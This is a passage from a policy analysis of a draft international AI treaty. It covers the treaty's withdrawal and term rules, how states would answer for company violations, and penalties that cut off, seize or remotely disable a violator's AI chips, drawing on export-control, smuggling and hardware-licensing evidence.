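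Finke and the draft treaty also differ on how a state should leave. Article XV of the draft allows withdrawal on the usual ground that extraordinary events have jeopardized a country's supreme interests, but it requires 12 months' notice, compared with three in the NPT. During that year the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face protective actions if it worked toward superintelligence.

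The rule is a direct response to North Korea's exit from the NPT. It goes further than the French proposal of 2004, which would have required a state to return only what it had acquired from others. The draft also covers chips and factories a country has built itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no close precedent for this.

The exit rule works only if a government that has decided to leave continues to cooperate. A state with 100,000 chips could stop cooperating on the day it gave notice and, within a year, complete fifteen training runs at a hundred times the limit. A strict exit rule may also discourage states from joining. If the United States concluded that China was cheating, it could leave under Article XV only after dismantling much of its own AI industry. It would more likely declare a material breach and suspend its obligations under the general law of treaties,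 which the draft does not address. In practice, the rule would probably bind smaller countries more than the two founders.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice before a signatory withdraws. In this scenario, the signatories are China and the members of NATO. If another country acquired enough chips to rival them, a signatory would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had shorter notice periods. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up.

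A shorter notice period reduces the danger that an outsider catches up but increases the danger that a member leaves to race ahead, so the choice between 4 and 12 months depends on which danger seems greater. With 100,000 chips available, neither period protects the remaining members much unless someone other than the departing member controls the chips before the notice begins.

Finke's agreement would also last only five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A short term makes signing easier for a government unsure how dangerous AI will be. But Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for a race. The parties would also have to renew the limits just when one of them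 might have the most to gain from refusing.

### Companies, copied models and few benefits to withdraw

Powerful members and slow decisions also weakened the nuclear and chemical treaties. AI adds problems those treaties have faced less often. One is that private companies develop most of the leading models. Governments ran the forbidden programs in the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria, so it made sense to hold them responsible, but a company could train a forbidden model without telling its government.

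The draft makes each state responsible for what happens on its territory. A state would have to punish illegal research, and to stop and report any forbidden run it found. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which could help expose violations by companies and their governments. Defectors, for example, did more than any inspector to reveal the Soviet biological weapons program.

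The draft does not promise milder treatment to a government that honestly reports a company's violation, so a government might hide the violation to avoid a penalty. But such a promise could let a cheating government blame a company for a project the government had secretly ordered, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work inside Biopreparat. Stopping the run, preserving the records and letting foreign inspectors question the staff would be better evidence of whether the government was involved than its claims about what it knew.

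A trained model is also much harder to take back than a missile or a stock of nerve agent, because it is a set of files that someone can copy to another country in hours. Inspectors could watch a company delete one copy, but they could not prove that no others existed. Iraq had a similar problem when it could not prove that it had destroyed its anthrax.

This changes the arithmetic of deterrence. The inequality in the first section assumed that a successful reaction takes away the violator's gain. If the reaction comes after training has finished, the violator keeps the gain G and only risks the penalty P, so cheating pays on average whenever

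G > pq × P.

If detection and reaction are each 90 percent likely, the penalty must now exceed 1.2 times the gain, instead of about a quarter of it. No realistic sanction could outweigh a gain that leaders believed would make their country dominant. Penalties for AI violations therefore have to interrupt training, or at least keep the violator from using the finished model on a large scale.

Finally, an AI agreement would give its members few benefits that could be taken away as a penalty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could take away Syria's vote, and the IAEA could cut Iran's technical assistance, though neither penalty changed much. Under the draft AI agreement, most members would have no Executive Council vote to lose. The United States and China would each have one, but could block its removal.

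Wasil and colleagues suggest offering members a share in the benefits of safe AI, which could also be suspended if a member broke the agreement. The draft does offer one large benefit, because only members could own or operate powerful AI chips. A country that imports its chips could suffer badly without them. The United States and China would suffer less if others cut them off, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own supply chain.

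## Withholding or disabling AI chips as a penalty

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can design or make them. The governments that control those companies could deny a violator the chips it needs to keep breaking an agreement. They can already block sales of new chips to the violator. Researchers have proposed several ways to switch off chips it already owns, but governments cannot do this yet.

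### Who controls the supply

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. Other American companies, such as Google and Amazon, design most of the rest. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of these chips. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need a special type of fast memory, made almost entirely by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American company Micron.

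The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could each seriously damage another country's supply of advanced chips. The United States has the most power because its export rules also cover foreign products made with American technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips through their narrow supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

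China is the country best able to withstand a chip cutoff. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), by BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted China's access to advanced chipmaking technology, including ASML's best machines. But China makes a growing number of AI chips itself. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of the Chinese market and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). These shares are based on the number of chips, regardless of how powerful each one is.

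### New chips and installed chips

The simplest penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator, along with the machines and memory it would need to make them. This does not require the violator's cooperation, but the violator keeps every chip it already has.

An agreement could also require a violator to surrender chips, as Syria surrendered its declared chemical weapons. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this penalty. Members would look for the chips by combining supply records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. But a government can refuse to open its data centers, so surrender depends on its consent or on force.

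Disabling chips where they are would avoid that problem, because the violator would not have to hand anything over. However, the violator would need to have accepted chips with a working off-switch before the breach. No special hardware is necessary for chips that a violator rents in other countries, because the owner can close the account.

| Penalty | What the violator loses | How soon | Possible today? |
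|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new supply | Future growth | Months to years | Yes |
| End foreign rentals | Chips it uses abroad | Days, if the owners comply | Yes |
| Surrender of chips | Chips that inspectors can find | Weeks to months | Only with consent or force |
| Disable installed chips | Chips with a working off-switch | At once, or when a license runs out | No |

### What export controls have done to China

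The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls do not punish the breach of an agreement, so they are poor evidence of whether a cutoff would change a government's conduct, though much better evidence of how far a cutoff can limit a country's computing capacity.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies could use computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100 chips, or 14 percent of the world total. The plausible range was 1.8 to 4.8 million.

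| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | Plausible range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

The controls had gaps from the start. The 2022 rules covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower connections and sold about 237,000 of them to Chinese customers in a year, before the US government restricted those too.

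Smuggling also continued. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, found that restricted chips were still arriving after years of controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, enough power for roughly a million H100s. The wide range of estimates would be a serious problem for an order to surrender chips, because a violator could hand over every chip on its official list and keep hundreds of thousands that nobody had counted.

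Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials were already studying the practice in August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a license when data centers anywhere use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. In the same rule, the bureau also requires licenses for most chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose easy access to chips. The United States had used similar pressure on foreign banks to reduce Iran's oil sales.

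Chinese companies quickly warned of delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power and that the company's next models would probably take longer to train (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Another developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its main releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its foreign computing power, according to a South Korean news report (Jeong, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, 2026). Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors, according to Ahmed (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). These are early forecasts, and the rental providers have until February 2027 to comply.

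The research firm Rhodium Group modeled the longer-term effects of chip controls in a December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*. If the United States strictly enforced controls on rentals, smuggling and the sale of one fairly powerful Nvidia chip, its lead in computing power over China would double in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if China struggled to make its own chips, but only 5 times if it succeeded. Chinese analysts quoted by the state-run Global Times said that tighter controls could speed up the move to domestic chips (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but they gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to accept domestic chips.

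Chinese developers have also made up for scarce chips by training their models on answers from American models, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes the practice as a new challenge to the chip restrictions. Distillation lets a developer catch up with less computing power, but it requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is less useful to a violator trying to build the world's most capable model.

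Enforcement was slow even though the United States needed no other country's vote. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The Commerce Department blacklisted it on 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had delayed the blacklisting for months and paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The United States had only eight export control officers abroad in 2025. It planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress funds them.

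US export controls on AI chips have probably reduced China's computing power a lot, but nobody knows how many chips it would have bought without them. Chinese developers have still produced models only months behind the leading American ones. A similar cutoff, used as a penalty, would slow but not stop a violator that has its own chip industry.

### How quickly a cutoff would work

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that China would have 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. Jeong reported that, before the rental rule, the institute expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027. If all new supply had stopped at the end of 2026, including Chinese production, China would have missed out on the expected increase of 4.2 million but kept the 4.6 million it already had. Working together, 1 percent of those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred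 times the draft treaty's limit, in about 50 days.

A supply cut is therefore too slow to stop a training run that has already begun. It works better in a long dispute, in which the violator's rivals can keep buying newer chips while the violator cannot. Ending the violator's rentals of computing power abroad works faster. The same think tank estimated that about 24 percent of China's computing power was in other countries. The owners of those data centers could cut it off without entering China.

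Better training methods weaken all these penalties. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a country that gets no new chips can still train much better models every year. Even disabling nine tenths of its chips would set it back only about two years, because by then the same capability would need only a ninth of the computing. The delay might be longer, since researchers need chips to test new methods, but a violator could also copy methods that others publish.

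The violator's rivals would benefit from the same methods, so a cutoff could keep it behind them for much longer than two years. That is enough if the agreement is meant to protect a military or commercial lead, but not if it exists because a sufficiently capable model would be dangerous no matter who trained it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts test what models can do and regularly lower the computing limit as methods improve. Penalties would then have to reach smaller and smaller clusters, which are easier to hide and have more ordinary uses.

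### Licenses, remote shutdown and shared keys

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license, in the form of a digital key, that unlocks a chip for a set number of operations. After that many operations, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new license. To penalize a violator, the licensing authority would only have to stop issuing it new licenses. The chip would not need an internet connection, so a violator could not avoid the penalty by taking it offline.

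Each license would have to cover only a small amount of computing work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with a week of licensed work left could perform another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the draft treaty's limit for a new model. With one day left, it could still perform about four times the limit. Smaller licenses would give a violator less time, but a technical failure or a late renewal could then quickly stop hospitals and businesses from using AI.

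Remote shutdown would let an authority act before a license ran out, but a violator could block the command by disconnecting its data center. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, combines the two ideas in chips that would need regular authorization, report their location and lock themselves if someone tampered with them. It proposes these measures as a supplement to export controls.

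Either system gives great power to whoever controls the licenses. If the United States alone controls them, it can disable other countries' chips but never has to disable its own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the option of rival states sharing control, so that a chip runs only with approval from several of them. The number of approvals required matters, because if either the United States or China could approve a license alone, a violator would renew its own. If both had to approve, each could shut down the other's chips, even without a breach, and the other would probably retaliate within days.

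A third keyholder, such as a group of other countries, could reduce this danger. If any two of the three could approve a license, neither the United States nor China could renew its own licenses or block the other's without help. As with snapback, a violator would need other countries' support to keep its benefits. But the third keyholder would decide every serious dispute between them, and both would put it under intense pressure.

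### What exists and whether anyone would trust it

No international system exists for licensing or disabling AI chips, although the H100 already has security features that protect private data and check whether its software is genuine. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that an update to a chip's built-in software could, within a year, add a licensing lock to existing chips that have the right security features. An attacker with expensive equipment could probably break the lock, but might find it hard to do so reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 off-switch proposal would be harder to defeat because it spreads thousands of separate locks across each chip, but it would work only on new chip designs.

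A government has far more money and time to attack these locks than a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a government's attack. If a state extracted the secret key that identifies a chip, it could make the chip report a false location. In 2024 they concluded that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, although they thought engineers could design one type of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years.

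They also describe a less drastic restriction that relies on physical inspection. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that each group could answer users' questions but could not exchange data fast enough for a large training run. As a penalty, this would leave a violator its existing AI services but remove much of its ability to train new models. Governments might be more willing to use it than a total shutdown, but the inspectors would need continued access to the data centers.

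Many governments would object to chips that a foreign power could switch off. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that invasive checks raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, and that nobody has established how well some of the hardware methods would work in practice. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in chips sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

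Nvidia had a commercial interest in giving this warning, but the danger is real, because someone who stole the keys could disable a large part of a country's computing power at once. No major power is likely to run its military AI on chips that a rival can turn off, so governments would seek exemptions for the most worrying projects first. The locks would also be of little use for enforcement if either side doubted that the other's factories were installing them. Inspectors would have to examine Chinese and American designs and test chips as they left the factory.

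### Retaliation and violators that control the supply

A country that loses access to chips can respond by withholding exports that other countries need. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers worldwide need and that are mostly refined in China. Within weeks, China and the United States reached a truce. China suspended the new controls, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation could again keep the United States from fully enforcing its chip controls.

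On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rental rule, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover running restricted models in other countries, but not using them through a website or an app, and would exempt technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Controls like these would do little harm to the United States, which has stronger models of its own. They could do more harm to third countries that depend on Chinese models, and so discourage those countries from joining a penalty against China.

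The bigger problem is that chip penalties would have little effect on the United States if it were the violator. It has most of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan could stop making chips for American companies, and the Netherlands could stop selling machines to American chipmakers, but both depend on American protection. Even if they acted, American companies would keep the chips they already had.

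The existing American controls on China also weaken the threat of withholding chips, as renewed American sanctions weakened the threat of sanctions against Iran after 2018. Washington could restore the threat by offering China chips or computing power in return for signing an agreement, then taking them away after a breach. Rhodium Group considers a scenario in which Chinese companies could rent chips through large American cloud companies. Those companies could cut off a violator within hours, but until then China would have more computing power than it has under strict controls. In that scenario, the American lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times China's computing power by 2030. The bargain makes sense only if Washington would end a profitable business after a breach, and the Megaspeed case gives reason to doubt that it would.

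### What has to be ready before a breach

Governments would first need a reliable count of existing chips, because they cannot seize or disable chips they do not know about. Scher and Thiergart write that work on tracking chips and their supply chain has to start early, as does work on secure add-ons and data centers that rival states both trust. Smuggling makes the count harder every year. An amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips could help, if the owners believed they could keep the chips.

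New chips would need locks that both the United States and China had tested and failed to break. Rapid growth in computing power would help, because new chips would soon make up a large share of the total. If every chip China added in 2027 had a lock, and its computing power grew as the Institute for Progress expected, locked chips would provide nearly half of that power by the end of the year. The older, unlocked chips would still be enough for very large training runs, so they would have to stay under inspection until their owners replaced them.

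The parties would also have to agree on who holds the keys, how many approvals a license needs, how long it lasts and what evidence justifies refusing one. Essential civilian services would need a protected supply of computing power that is too small for a forbidden training run. A penalized state would need a clear way to get its licenses back.

A supply cut would require the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to commit in advance to stop sales when an agreed finding or deadline triggered the penalty. They would need laws that allowed them to do so immediately, and perhaps a fund to compensate companies for lost sales. China would have to make the same commitment for its own chip exports. Without such commitments, each government would decide only after the breach whether to give up the sales, while the violator continued training.
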